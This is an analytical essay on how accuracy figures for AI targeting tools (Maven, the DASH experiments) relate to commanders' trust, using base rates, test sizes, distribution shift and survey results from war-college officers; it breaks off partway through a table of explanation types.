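Statisticians call a gain "significant" when chance alone would rarely produce it, even if the gain is small. Suppose the old version labels 90% of 20,000 test images correctly, and the new version labels 91% of another 20,000 correctly. If the two were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this big in fewer than one comparison in 1,000. The gain is therefore significant, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4 to 1.6 percentage points. With only 1,000 images per version, chance would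 produce a gap at least this big about 45% of the time, so the result would be very weak evidence of improvement. A developer who tests on enough images can therefore get a significant result from a very small gain.

This gain cuts errors only from 10 per hundred to 9, which an officer who worked with both versions would probably never notice. In a small test, even a large gain may not be statistically significant. If one version makes 10 mistakes in 50 cases and its successor makes 4, errors have fallen by more than half, but the difference isn't significant at the usual 5% level.

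A one-point improvement may matter for one decision and not for another. An officer choosing which version to install should pick the better one, other things being equal. A commander deciding whether analysts must check every nomination will probably give the same order at 91% as at 90%, unless the costs of error put the threshold for requiring checks between the two.

The number of errors also depends on how many targets the software processes. Katrina Manson says in GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models, and 5,000 with them. If the invented accuracy rates above applied to those targets, the old version would make 100 errors a day and the more accurate version 450. Manson also describes an army artillery targeter who was sceptical at first but ended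 up clicking "accept, accept, accept". Faster software could leave someone like him with more errors to catch, even if it is also more accurate.

### Base rates and false alarms

A commander can't tell from overall accuracy how likely a particular nomination is to be right. For example, an area might contain 10,000 objects, of which 100 are valid targets and the rest are things like farm trucks and cranes. A detector finds 90 of the 100 targets but also flags 5% of the other 9,900 objects, which makes 495 false alarms. Of the 585 nominations the staff receive, only 90 are right, so the positive predictive value, the share of nominations that are correct, is 15%.

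Developers could improve this detector by reducing its false alarms or by making it find more of the real targets.

| | Original | Fewer false alarms | More targets found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 1% | 5% |
| Valid targets flagged (of 100) | 90 | 90 | 99 |
| Other objects flagged (of 9,900) | 495 | 99 | 495 |
| Nominations that are right | 15% | 48% | 17% |
| All objects classified correctly | 95% | 99% | 95% |

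After a fivefold cut in false alarms, most nominations are still wrong. For nine in ten to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 1,000. The bottom row is nearly useless here, because a program that flagged nothing would also classify 99% of the objects correctly.

The nominations are so often wrong because targets are so rare. The general formula is

positive predictive value = (d × b) / (d × b + f × (1 − b)),

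where d is the share of real targets that the detector finds, f is the false-alarm rate, and b, the base rate, is the share of all objects that are targets. In the example b is 1%. At an enemy vehicle park where half the objects are targets, 95% of the original detector's nominations would be right. A developer who tests it on equal numbers of launchers and cranes will get 95% too, and can honestly report that figure to a commander who is searching farmland and will get 15%.

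The US National Security Agency's SKYNET programme applied machine learning to phone records from 55 million people in Pakistan to rate them as possible terrorists, a task with a very low base rate. According to Best Practice AI, which summarises an Ars Technica article on leaked documents, the agency aimed for a false-alarm rate of 0.008% while missing half of the people it was looking for. On 55 million people, 0.008% is about 4,400 false alarms. If the population had included 2,000 terrorists (an invented number), the programme would have found 1,000 of them, and fewer than one in five of the people it flagged would have been terrorists. A high score wasn't an order to strike, but any later check would have had to remove thousands of innocent people.

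Analysts usually screen detections before they reach a commander, and good screening changes these figures a great deal. If analysts throw out nine in ten false alarms and keep every real target, the share of nominations that are correct rises from 15% to 65% with the original detector, and from 48% to 90% with the one that raises fewer false alarms. The commander would then benefit greatly from the better detector if the analysts kept checking as carefully when they saw fewer mistakes. Research on automation bias gives some reason to think they would become less careful.

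### Failures too rare to show up in a test

Some mistakes, such as labelling an ambulance as a launcher, are so bad that a commander would want them to be extremely rare, and it takes a lot of testing to show that they are. If a system fails at a rate p and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After n clean trials, testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. To show that it is below 1 in 1,000, they need about 3,000 trials with no failures, or about 4,700 with one.

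By the same rule, an officer who has watched the software get 60 recommendations in a row right can rule out only failure rates above about 5%. A good system can also fail a demanding test. If passing requires 3,000 trials without a failure, a system that fails on average once in 10,000 trials has a 26% chance of not passing.

Showing that a rare failure has become rarer is harder still. Suppose the rate falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. Testers would need roughly 47,000 trials of each version for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. If a new version has no serious failures in 200 trials, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%, so a commander who feels no more confident after hearing that result may be reading the evidence correctly.

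All of these figures are valid only if the trials are independent. Three thousand video frames of one truck on one afternoon are closer to one trial than to 3,000.

### New conditions and enemy deception

The arithmetic also assumes that test conditions match the conditions of use. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) illustrates distribution shift with software that finds flooded buildings in overhead images. Software trained on images of Houston may not work in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks very different. Operators can't always tell when a system has started to do worse. The paper therefore recommends testing under different operational conditions and telling users where the system does well or badly.

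Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reported a case that Major General Daniel Simpson, an Air Force intelligence official, described in December 2021. An experimental target-recognition program had done well when its sensor viewed one surface-to-surface missile at a slant. When testers gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above, Simpson said it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time". The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the result doesn't show which change caused the drop in accuracy. Simpson's figure was also a rough one for an experimental program five years ago, so it is weak evidence of how accurate detectors are now.

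Simpson was more worried by the program's confidence score, which stayed at 90%. The "90% success rate" in the headline is this score, and no test had found the program to be right that often. A typical image classifier divides 100% among its labels, even when an image is unlike anything in its training data, and one label may still get nearly all of it. A commander can read "90%" on a screen as nine chances in ten only if testers have compared such scores with the right answers under similar conditions.

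Armed forces often can't fix this by collecting more varied training data. They may have huge amounts of overhead imagery but very little from other angles, and Defense One points out that pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles are much harder to get than pictures of pedestrians. Developers increasingly fill the gaps with artificial images.

US forces ran into the problem when they began helping Ukraine find Russian vehicles in February 2022. In the podcast *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson recalls that the software "wasn't adapted to Ukraine or to snow or to tanks". Staff gathered more satellite images and pressed the companies to retrain the algorithms overnight.

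An average score can hide a weakness in particular conditions. Suppose a detector is right 80% of the time on clear days and 40% in snow, and a new version raises the clear-day figure to 90% but does no better in snow. If one test image in ten shows snow, the overall score rises from 76% to 85%. A commander operating in snow during a Ukrainian winter would be right to trust the new version no more than the old one.

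Enemy deception is worse than bad weather because the enemy can look for the cases the detector gets wrong. If the detector misses one launcher in a hundred because of an unusual kind of netting, an enemy who finds out will put that netting on every launcher. The old failure rate is then almost useless to the commander for predicting how many launchers the detector will miss.

Decoys can undo much of the benefit of reducing false alarms. Suppose the earlier example also included 300 dummy launchers, and the detector flagged 90% of them, as it does real ones. The share of correct nominations would fall from 15% to 11% with the original detector, and from 48% to 20% with the version that raises fewer false alarms. The developers' work on cranes and farm trucks would still help, but much less than the commander would expect from the test results.

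### What an update does to old evidence

Retraining the algorithms overnight may have been right in Ukraine, but it also gave officers software with almost no track record. Test results apply to the version that the testers used, so 3,000 clean trials of the old version do not count as 3,000 trials of the new one. Engineers who fix a rule-based program can often work out which functions the change affects. This is harder with retraining, which can adjust millions of weights at once, so a detector that has become better in snow may have become worse in sand.

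If the change was small, the old results remain a reasonable first guess at how the new version will perform. Testers can also run the new version on the old cases, but this will find only the failures that those cases expose.

A net gain can also conceal many new errors. Take the improvement from 90% to 91% again, this time with both versions labelling the same 20,000 images. Errors fall from 2,000 to 1,800. The new version may have corrected 200 old errors and introduced none, or it may have corrected 1,200 and introduced 1,000. The score is 91% either way, but in the second case more than half of the remaining errors are ones that analysts have never seen the software make. An analyst who had learned when to doubt the old version could be worse at judging when to trust the new one, at least for a while, even though it is more accurate. Commanders would do well to ask for the number of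 new errors as well as the net gain.

### The DASH experiments

A battle plan is harder to score than a detector's label, which is either right or wrong. Nobody carries out the plan in an experiment, so someone has to judge whether it would have worked. In 2025 the US Air Force ran three experiments with AI planning tools in Las Vegas, called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). The official accounts are much more favourable than what some of the officers involved told reporters.

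In the summer, DASH 2 tested tools that choose a weapon for a given target. Henley's official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, reports that the machines produced recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as human-only teams, with accuracy "on par with human performance". It also says that, in one case, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%.

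Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the team that led the experiments, was more cautious. He told reporters that the software produced ten plans in about eight seconds while staff took about 16 minutes to produce three, but that the machine's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gives the example of the software recommending a weapon with an infrared sensor for a cloudy day. He blamed the errors on developers having two weeks to build the tools, and expected later versions to do better. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) points out that such subtle errors are harder for people to catch than absurd ones.

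The two accounts of DASH 2 are compatible if the human teams also produced plans that wouldn't work. But the official account gives no human error rate, so "on par" could mean that both did well or that both did poorly. The improvement to 90% is a projection, and Henley doesn't describe a new test that confirmed it. The sample was also smaller than it looks. Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions, but for only about 20 problems, and overlooking one factor, such as cloud, could spoil hundreds of solutions. Even a perfect record on 20 independent problems would be compatible with a failure rate of almost 14%.

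In the autumn, DASH 3 gave the tools broader problems, such as moving aircraft whose home base was damaged or protecting a drifting Navy ship. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the plans people made. People took about 19 minutes, while the machines took less than one.

The 97% is the score of the best tool from seven teams, and the best of several scores tends to overstate how accurate the winning tool is. If all seven tools were really right 90% of the time and each produced 30 plans, the chance of at least one scoring 97% or better would be about 76%. Such luck can't explain a gap as wide as 97% against 48%, but the conditions of the experiment may explain part of it.

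Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the work, listed several of those conditions in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately took people outside their normal training and put them under stress. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone worked with unclassified substitutes for their usual networks and data. People and machines received the same briefing of about 20 pages, but the company behind the best tool reformatted the spreadsheets and translated the text so that its software could use them. Ohlund said none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

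The result is still useful, because real staffs also face unfamiliar problems under pressure, and people who forget half of a briefing can make bad plans. It suggests that a good tool with well-prepared data can beat overloaded people. A commander can learn much less from it about how the tool would compare with an experienced staff using its own systems. It also doesn't show that developers have fixed the weather problem from DASH 2, since the simulation didn't fully include weather and the organisers introduced effects such as airfield closures by hand.

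Henley also reports that participants' trust rose steadily during DASH 3. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who was sceptical at first, said that the tools were user-friendly and saved time, and that some of their outputs were "about 80% solutions", good enough to build on. Building on such outputs seems a sensible way to use an imperfect planner. But her reasons come from working with the tools and have little to do with the scores, and she might have trusted a less accurate tool just as much if it had been equally pleasant to use.

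### Accuracy figures for systems in use

Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, whose squadron hosted DASH, says in SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’* that a new capability "has got to be measured against something" before anyone can call it beneficial. Very few such measurements are public for systems that armed forces already use.

The earliest accuracy figure for Maven dates from its first deployment to the Middle East, in December 2017. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that a week into combat trials, the algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy. That figure means little to a commander without knowing what the testers counted. If 80% accuracy meant that the algorithm found 80% of the objects of interest and wrongly flagged 20% of the others, and one object in ten was of interest, then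 only 31% of its detections were right.

Later claims of improvement are often vaguer. After an 18th Airborne Corps exercise in October 2021, the officer in charge of its AI targeting said that AI had cut the time for a decision from perhaps five hours to one "while also improving accuracy", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. A commander would need to know how accurate the process was before and after AI was introduced.

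Battlefield results don't settle the question either. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, finds no evidence that Maven reduced harm to civilians or made targeting more accurate. In Somalia, where the software arrived in December 2017, harm to civilians increased. But the number of strikes that Maven aided is secret, and the Trump administration had loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia earlier that year, so the increase doesn't show that the software caused it.

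In the only published comparison with people, soldiers correctly identify a tank 84% of the time, while Maven does so about 60% of the time and only 30% in snow. These are Bloomberg figures from early 2024, as relayed by The Kyiv Independent. They are the closest public figures to a human baseline for a fielded targeting system, but they are second-hand and more than two years old, and they leave out false alarms and the size of the test. No equivalent figure appears to be public for the version of Maven that US forces used against Iran.

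If the comparison is fair, Maven was clearly worse than soldiers at recognising tanks, but it could still have helped them. Soldiers miss 16 tanks in 100 and the software misses 40. If their misses are unrelated, both miss the same tank only about six times in 100, and together they find 94%. If the software finds only tanks that soldiers would have found anyway, together they find 84%, and the software adds nothing except speed. Two separate averages can't show which is true. Testers would have to record which tanks each missed, and how many false alarms the soldiers had to deal with.

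There is no human figure to compare with the software's result in snow. A commander has good reason to ignore the software in snow if soldiers recognise 80% of the tanks in the same images. If they recognise only 35%, the software is nearly as good as they are and much faster.

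## Why greater accuracy may not be enough

Even a commander who had all these figures, for people and software in every kind of weather, might not rely more on a system after it improved. One senior US officer wrote in a survey, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is," but added that AI was a big part of the military's future and that this also had to be considered. If many commanders think this way, developers can't earn their confidence just by reducing errors. The comment may not rule out regular use, though, since an officer can use a system every day and still always want to supervise it.

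### What officers at the war colleges said

The comment comes from an experiment that Paul Lushenko, a professor at the US Army War College, ran in October 2023 with officers studying there and at the Naval War College. The US military draws its generals and admirals from officers like these. The experiment, reported in *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026), used a conjoint design, which varies several features of a description at random so that a researcher can separate their effects. Each officer read about a large war against a peer adversary in which US Army forces adopt a new AI-enabled technology. Nine features varied: the technology's platform, purpose, precision and autonomy, the civilians it harmed, the soldiers it saved, its contribution to the mission, who regulated it and which other country used it. The officers rated nine such descriptions on a five-point scale from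 strong distrust to strong trust, which Lushenko converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

Nearly 100 officers gave usable answers, which made over 800 ratings, according to Lushenko (2024), in *Trust but verify*. It was a convenience sample, so the results don't represent the armed forces as a whole. These were the main effects:

| Change in the description | Average change in trust (scale 0 to 1) |
| --- | --- |
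| Precision: moderate to maximum | +0.11 |
| Purpose: strikes to intelligence collection | +0.07 |
| Control: shared between human and machine to fully autonomous | −0.09 |
| Civilian casualties: 0–2 to the highest level | −0.31 |
| Contribution to the mission: medium to high | +0.05 |
| Regulation: none to international | +0.09 |

Accuracy mattered to these officers, but going from moderate to maximum precision raised trust by less than half a point on the original five-point scale. If the effects are additive, making the system fully autonomous would cancel most of that gain. The officers were especially wary of full autonomy in strikes. They also trusted a system less if people operated it entirely by hand, so more human control didn't always mean more trust.

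Harm to civilians had by far the largest effect, though saving soldiers also mattered. One officer would accept civilian casualties if the technology saved at least as many US soldiers, but would distrust any system that killed a thousand or more civilians to save at most two soldiers. The experiment gave the officers these numbers as facts, whereas a commander can only estimate them before approving a real strike. Its largest effect therefore comes from information that a commander wouldn't have.

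The officers' average trust was 0.67 with international regulation and 0.66 with US regulation, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. They seem to have cared much more about whether the technology was regulated than about who regulated it, although Lushenko emphasises international regulation and some officers said they wanted it.

He also stresses the officers' scepticism, but the ratings support this only in part, because on the whole the officers mildly trusted the technology. Average trust was between 0.59 and 0.70 at every level of precision, or about 3.4 to 3.8 on a scale where 3 is neutral. It fell below neutral, to 0.47, when the harm to civilians was greatest.

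The officers read about a technology that military forces use in battle, on the ground, in the air or in space, although the article presents the results as evidence about strategic decisions in the war room. None of the officers received a recommendation or had to approve one. The results are therefore better evidence of which kinds of military AI officers like than of how they would treat advice about a target.

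Younger people may demand less accuracy. In November 2023 Lushenko gave the survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, the programme that trains officers at American universities. They trusted the technology more than the senior officers did and were more willing to accept less accurate systems, particularly when those contributed most to the mission. It isn't clear whether the difference is generational or whether officers become more demanding with experience. If experience is the reason, today's cadets will want more accuracy by the time they command.

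The British evidence is weaker than Lushenko's account suggests. He writes that senior British officers weigh much the same factors when they judge AI, citing a study by Miron, Sattler and colleagues (2025), *Integrating Human Augmentation in the Defence Sphere*. But that study was about human augmentation, the use of science or technology to take a person's body or mind beyond its normal abilities. The researchers held nine focus groups and surveyed 43 serving personnel about nine ethical principles, such as informed consent and privacy. Some of the principles, including transparency and accountability, would also apply to AI, but the participants weren't judging software that recommends targets. The Alan Turing Institute's *AI Won't Replace the General* (2025) is more relevant, as it draws on interviews about military AI with defence practitioners, lawyers and people leading its adoption.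 It lists technical limits, legal accountability and the involvement of private companies among the difficulties of using AI in battlefield command, and a more accurate model would ease only the technical limits.

### Supporting systems that they do not trust

*US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko, 2023) describes another experiment Lushenko ran at the same two colleges that month, with five groups of officers. Four groups read about AI used for either tactical or strategic decisions, with either human or machine oversight, and the fifth got none of these details. The officers then rated their trust in the technology and their support for it.

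Compared with the fifth group, trust was 18.8% lower for strategic decisions under machine oversight and 10.5% lower for strategic decisions under human oversight. The officers most supported AI that makes tactical decisions under machine oversight, and they supported it significantly more than they trusted it. Lushenko suggests that they expect such systems to shorten the time between finding and hitting a target, which their leaders consider decisive, and that they may feel obliged to embrace a kind of warfare they don't like.

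The "approval" in the title refers to adopting a technology, and an officer who wants the army to own a system may still reject many of its recommendations. It can also be reasonable to support a system one doesn't trust, because trust ratings describe only the system, while support also depends on the alternatives. A missile-warning system that misses one attack in four doesn't deserve much trust, but a base with no other warning would be foolish to refuse it.

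### When a better system should change nothing

Even a perfectly rational commander's reliance would not rise smoothly with accuracy. Suppose a commander values a correct strike at 1, a mistaken strike at −19 and no strike at 0. If a recommendation has a probability p of being right, approving it is worth p − 19(1 − p) on average, which is positive only when p is above 95%.

| Chance that the recommendation is right | Average value of approving it |
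| --- | --- |
| 80% | −3.0 |
| 90% | −1.0 |
| 95% | 0 |
| 97% | +0.4 |

The commander should reject the recommendation at both 80% and 90% accuracy. The improvement cuts the average loss from approving by two-thirds, but not striking is still better. The commander should still reject the recommendation at 94%, but approve it at 96%. An officer who hasn't changed behaviour after years of progress may be following this rule, and so may one who suddenly starts approving recommendations after a small gain in accuracy.

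The number 19 is only an example, and software can't supply the real one. A system can estimate how likely it is that the object is a launcher, but somebody has to decide how bad it would be to hit a farm truck instead. *Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2022) similarly argues that when machine learning makes prediction easier, good data and clear human judgement become more valuable.

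The threshold also depends on the target. If the launcher is about to fire on a city, the commander may consider sparing it as bad as a mistaken strike. Rejecting the recommendation then costs 19p on average, and approving it is better whenever p is above 19/39, about 49%. The rise from 80% to 90% again doesn't change the decision, this time because the commander should already approve at 80%. Lushenko cites a survey by Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider that found something similar in practice: people who coordinated air support for ground troops preferred crewed aircraft to drones when the troops were under fire. Drone operators in particular disputed the result.

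All this assumes that the recommendation is the only evidence. Suppose a second drone checks each target, confirming 90% of the real launchers and wrongly confirming 30% of the mistaken ones. Of 100 recommendations from the 80% version, it confirms 72 right ones and 6 wrong ones, so 92% of the confirmed recommendations are right. From the 90% version, it confirms 81 right ones and 3 wrong ones, so 96% are right. With a threshold of 95%, the commander should refuse even confirmed recommendations from the old version but approve confirmed ones from the new version. An improvement that wouldn't change the commander's decision by itself can therefore change it when combined with other evidence, provided that the drone and the software tend to make different mistakes.

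Commanders will also have different thresholds. If a hundred officers each start relying on a system at their own point between 50% and 99% accuracy, their average reliance rises steadily although no single officer's does. Lushenko's averages therefore can't show whether individuals have thresholds. Average trust was 0.59 for moderate precision, 0.62 for substantial and 0.70 for maximum, and only maximum precision stood out clearly. Many officers' thresholds may lie near the top, or the step from substantial to maximum precision may simply have seemed bigger to them than the step before it.

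### The argument that no improvement will satisfy

Commanders may never approve a system, however much it improves. This argument is more pessimistic than the threshold rule, under which they eventually approve a system that is good enough. Commanders answer for each individual strike, and they can't tell from a better average which recommendations are bad. The errors that remain after years of improvement may be ones that no person would make, which makes them harder to foresee. Commanders may also demand greater accuracy as the system improves, or never say how much they require.

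Each of these claims contains some truth, but together they prove less than they seem to.

### Answering for one strike

Breaking Defense's *The Art of Command, The Science of AI* quotes James McPherson, then a senior Army official, telling a 2019 conference that US commanders "will always retain full responsibility for the weapons they employ". Knowing that an AI system is right 97 times in 100 is little comfort to a commander responsible for a strike that killed a family.

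Human analysts also make mistakes, and a commander can't look inside an analyst's head any more than inside a neural network. Analysts who explain their conclusions may leave out what really convinced them. If commanders had to reject advice that is only right on average because they are responsible for each individual decision, they couldn't accept advice from anyone. They already approve strikes on the advice of fallible people and are held responsible for those strikes too.

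A commander can, however, question an analyst about this particular truck and send the analyst home after a careless mistake. One officer in Lushenko's survey wanted more than 95% accuracy from "strike systems without a human to hold accountable". This condition suggests that the officer wants some of that accuracy to make up for the missing accountability. If so, making someone answerable for the software's recommendations might lower the required figure without any change to the software.

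The usual way to build confidence in military AI is to keep a human in control. *Trust in AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that insisting on "meaningful human control" is no longer enough, because AI is spreading through so much of the work of command. The officers' preference for shared control doesn't settle whether such control is adequate, since they can't judge from a survey description whether the human would have the time or information to catch a mistake.

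Fear of blame is a less noble reason for caution than responsibility, and the two are easy to confuse. Suppose an officer believes that a mistaken strike will do twice as much damage if software recommended it, because the inquiry will be harsher. The officer then counts a mistake as 38 rather than 19, and the threshold rises from 95% to about 97.4%. The extra caution protects the officer's career but does not make the estimate of civilian harm more accurate. Fear of blame can also make officers rely more on the software. Lushenko refers to research showing that people tend to blame the machine when a human-machine team makes a mistake, and an officer who expects this may feel safer following the software than overruling it.

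Lushenko thinks that approval from above may protect commanders from blame, and his survey gives this weak support. Officers who believed that Congress should approve the use of AI trusted it more, by 0.14, but the result wasn't significant at the usual 5% level. International rules might appeal to officers for the same reason. But officers might also believe that regulated systems are better tested, and then the effect would be about reliability. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

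A more accurate aid reduces the number of mistaken strikes only if the total number of strikes doesn't rise too much. Suppose a staff gets 15 of every 100 strikes wrong without AI and 10 wrong with it. Over 1,000 strikes, a commander who refuses the software orders 50 more mistaken strikes, although nobody may ever identify the additional victims. Wanting to feel personally sure of each strike is a poor reason to accept those deaths. But if the software's speed leads the commander to order 2,000 strikes instead of 1,000, 200 will be mistaken rather than 150. A commander who refuses the software for that reason is not avoiding responsibility, because the decision is based on how many people would die.

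### Knowing which recommendations will fail

The complaint about averages is valid when a commander has only the average. Suppose the old version of a system makes 100 recommendations, 40 with a 98% chance of being right and 60 with a 68% chance. The new version makes 60 at 98% and 40 at 78%, which raises the average from 80% to 90%. A commander who needs 95% and sees only the averages should reject everything from both versions, but one who can tell the strong recommendations from the weak ones should approve 40 from the old version and 60 from the new.

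So the commander would gain more from knowing which recommendations are strong than from the ten-point improvement in accuracy. A system could average 90% because every recommendation had exactly a 90% chance of being right. The commander should then approve none of them, which is fewer than with the less accurate system. For this kind of decision, developers might do better to improve the system's estimate of its own reliability than its accuracy.

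Brigadier General Richard Ross Coffman asked for something like this in 2019, when he was in charge of the Army's work on future armoured vehicles. Breaking Defense reported that he wanted any information from a machine to "come with a confidence factor". Testers have to check such a number against the right answers, as the Air Force program's constant 90% showed. Progress on that check can also be measured, so people who complain about averages are asking for a different measurement.

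### Errors that people would not make

Breaking Defense gives an example of how strange machine errors can be. Researchers altered a picture of a panda by less than 1%, too little for the human eye to notice, and an AI system then identified the animal as an ape. An analyst who has spent years seeing mistakes caused by fatigue and bad photographs would have no reason to expect this one.

Errors like this can be worse than ordinary ones. Suppose an ordinary mistake counts as 19 units of harm and a disaster, such as a strike on a hospital, counts as 200. An old version of a detector gets 10 recommendations in 100 wrong, nine of them ordinary mistakes and one a disaster, for a total of 371. The new version gets only five wrong, but two are disasters, so its total is 457. The commander would be right to trust the more accurate version less. But the developers' error here was to count mistakes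 rather than weigh them by harm. If they reduced the total harm, the commander would have good reason to trust the system more, even if its few remaining mistakes were bizarre.

Machine errors that differ from human ones can even be an advantage, because an analyst who looks at the image will usually notice when only the software has misread it. Like opacity, these errors are most dangerous where nobody can check the output.

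### A standard that rises, or that nobody states

Officers have named different standards. Coffman said automation should be at least "as good as a human", which he called less demanding than it sounds because people looking through a gunsight detect only 80 to 85% of what is there. Four years later, Lushenko's respondent wanted over 95% for strike systems without an accountable human, and another officer ruled out full trust at any level.

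Three people made these remarks about different things, so putting them in order of date doesn't show that the standard keeps rising. Coffman's figure is the share of objects that people find, which doesn't measure how many of their detections are wrong, while the 95% seems to refer to correct identifications. To show that standards rise with performance, researchers would have to ask the same officers what minimum performance they would accept before and after a system improved. Lushenko surveyed his officers only once, and he writes that he didn't explore how trust might change as AI matures.

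Early distrust of Maven doesn't show a rising standard either. In 2019 the four-star general in charge of Air Combat Command said he still didn't trust it. Maven's former director admitted that the early versions were right only a little more than half the time, so the general's distrust was reasonable. It would be evidence of an unreachable standard only if it had lasted after the software became much better.

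A fixed standard can also look like a rising one. Suppose a commander will tolerate 50 mistaken nominations a day. That requires 95% accuracy at 1,000 nominations a day and 99% at 5,000. Developers who have reached 97% in the meantime may feel that the commander has raised the standard, although the limit is still 50 mistakes a day. Commanders also have good reasons to demand more accuracy as a system takes on more serious work. Accuracy that is fine for suggesting where an analyst should look may be far too low for nominating targets.

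Ryan Close, who worked on air systems at the Army's night-vision laboratory, said in 2019 that people who certify equipment as safe hesitate to accept risk "without being able to understand every contingency". He said machine learning always involves things that are almost impossible to test for. A system could therefore improve every year and never meet that standard. But the military can't have held to it for long, because it has since given Maven to more than 100,000 people.

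It is hard to say whether a system falls short of a standard nobody has stated. General Robert Brown, who had commanded US Army Pacific and overseen hundreds of exercises and experiments, said that data might make up 75% of one decision and personal judgement 25%, and that in another decision it might be the other way round. That probably describes how commanders think accurately, but it gives a developer no clear target. Commanders could at least write down before a test what result would change their behaviour, for which task and in what conditions. If they then got that result and asked for more without giving a new reason, that would be some evidence for the pessimistic argument, which currently has very little.

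### What the experiments leave open

An obvious test is to vary a system's accuracy and observe what officers do. Lushenko varied only the accuracy described to participants, and he recorded ratings instead of decisions. Kahn and colleagues recorded decisions, but they varied a claim about testing instead of accuracy itself. The West Point cadets responded to that claim, even though more of them disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than people. This counts against the idea that future officers ignore evidence of quality.

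Neither experiment tests commanders who have to approve strikes. The war-college officers come closest in rank and experience, but they rated imaginary technologies in a classroom survey. A better test would give experienced officers a series of recommendations from a system that is right 80% of the time, then 90%, then 97%, tell them the results of their decisions, and set clear penalties for mistaken strikes and missed targets. Approvals that stayed flat and then jumped would show that the officers were using thresholds, while approvals that stayed flat even when the penalties clearly favoured using the system would show aversion to it.

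Some participants might not respond to accuracy at all. After an experiment with trainee officers and a remote gun, researchers wrote for the Australian Army Research Centre that most of their colleagues assume people always give an AI system's data some consideration, and that this may not be true. A detector that is right 99% of the time is no more useful to someone who ignores its labels than one that is right half the time.

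The test would also have to last long enough for officers to see the system fail. Lushenko cites a review which found that high initial trust in AI tends to fall as people see it make errors or perform worse than they expected. Horowitz (2026), discussing nuclear weapons, writes that technologies often go through a life cycle in which their perceived and actual effectiveness differ. He thinks uncertainty about AI might make leaders more cautious about using it in that setting. If he is right about the life cycle, officers surveyed in a single year may expect too much of a system or may have just been disappointed by it. The officers in Lushenko's survey answered in October 2023, well before US forces used AI on a large scale against Iran.

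### Forces that adopt systems first

Scharre writes in *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* that US forces in that war used AI to combine intelligence, help prioritise targets and plan groups of strikes. An officer who will never fully trust AI would behave very differently. If commanders had been waiting for a level of performance that never came, it is hard to see how the systems could have become so central so quickly.

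Scharre also writes that people who fight wars won't use technology they don't trust. If so, many officers must have trusted these tools. But the war-college officers who supported AI more than they trusted it suggest that people may use a system because their commanders have adopted it, their colleagues use it and the pace of operations leaves no alternative. The number of targets that US forces struck doesn't show which explanation is right, how many recommendations officers rejected, or how many targets they would have found without AI.

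Unpublished tests may also have given commanders good reasons for confidence, despite the lack of public accuracy figures. Outsiders can't tell whether a military adopted a system with evidence they can't see or with none.

Competition is another reason to adopt early. In Lushenko's 2023 experiment, officers who believed that other countries' use of AI forces the United States to follow also trusted the technology more. In the conjoint experiment, telling officers that China or Russia used a technology did not change their trust. The second finding is stronger evidence about cause because Lushenko assigned that information at random. The first may arise because officers who already like AI find the argument about competition more convincing. Competition could still push governments to buy systems without changing officers' opinions of them.

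Ukraine shows how forces can sensibly adopt a system that is far less than 95% accurate. Kirichenko (2025) reports that AI has raised the accuracy of strikes by small piloted drones from 30–50% to around 80%. These hit rates don't show how often the drones attacked the right target. If a person has already identified a tank and the drone misses it in an open field, the main loss is the drone. A failure might then do no more harm than a success does good, which would put the threshold described above at 50%. But 80% would be dangerously low in a town if the software also chose the target.

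Before a force adopts a system, someone has to argue that it is good enough to use. After adoption, an officer who rejects its recommendation may have to explain why, while a launcher is on the screen and more targets are waiting. That officer may approve a recommendation that is 80% likely to be right while still believing that a strike should require 95%.

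## What can be explained about a targeting recommendation

A commander who hesitates over a recommendation may want to know why the software made it. Suppose a drone films a truck beside a warehouse, and the software nominates the truck as a missile launcher with a score of 0.90. The score is based on the truck's heat signature, which resembles a launcher's, and its location, which matches an intelligence record of a launch site. The commander could receive six kinds of explanation, each answering a different question.

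| Explanation | What the commander might see | Question it answers | Question it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source evidence | The footage, the heat reading and the dated location record | What does the nomination rest on? | How did the software weigh it? |
| Confidence score | 0.90 | How strongly does the software favour "launcher"? | How often are such scores right in these conditions? |
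| Feature attribution | Location +0.50, heat +0.30 | Which features raised the score most? | Are the data behind them true and current? |
| Smallest reversing change | "Without the location record, no nomination" | What does the result hinge on? | Is the truck a launcher either way? |
| Similar past cases | Five earlier nominations, four of them launchers | What did cases like this turn out to be? | Are they alike in the ways that matter? |
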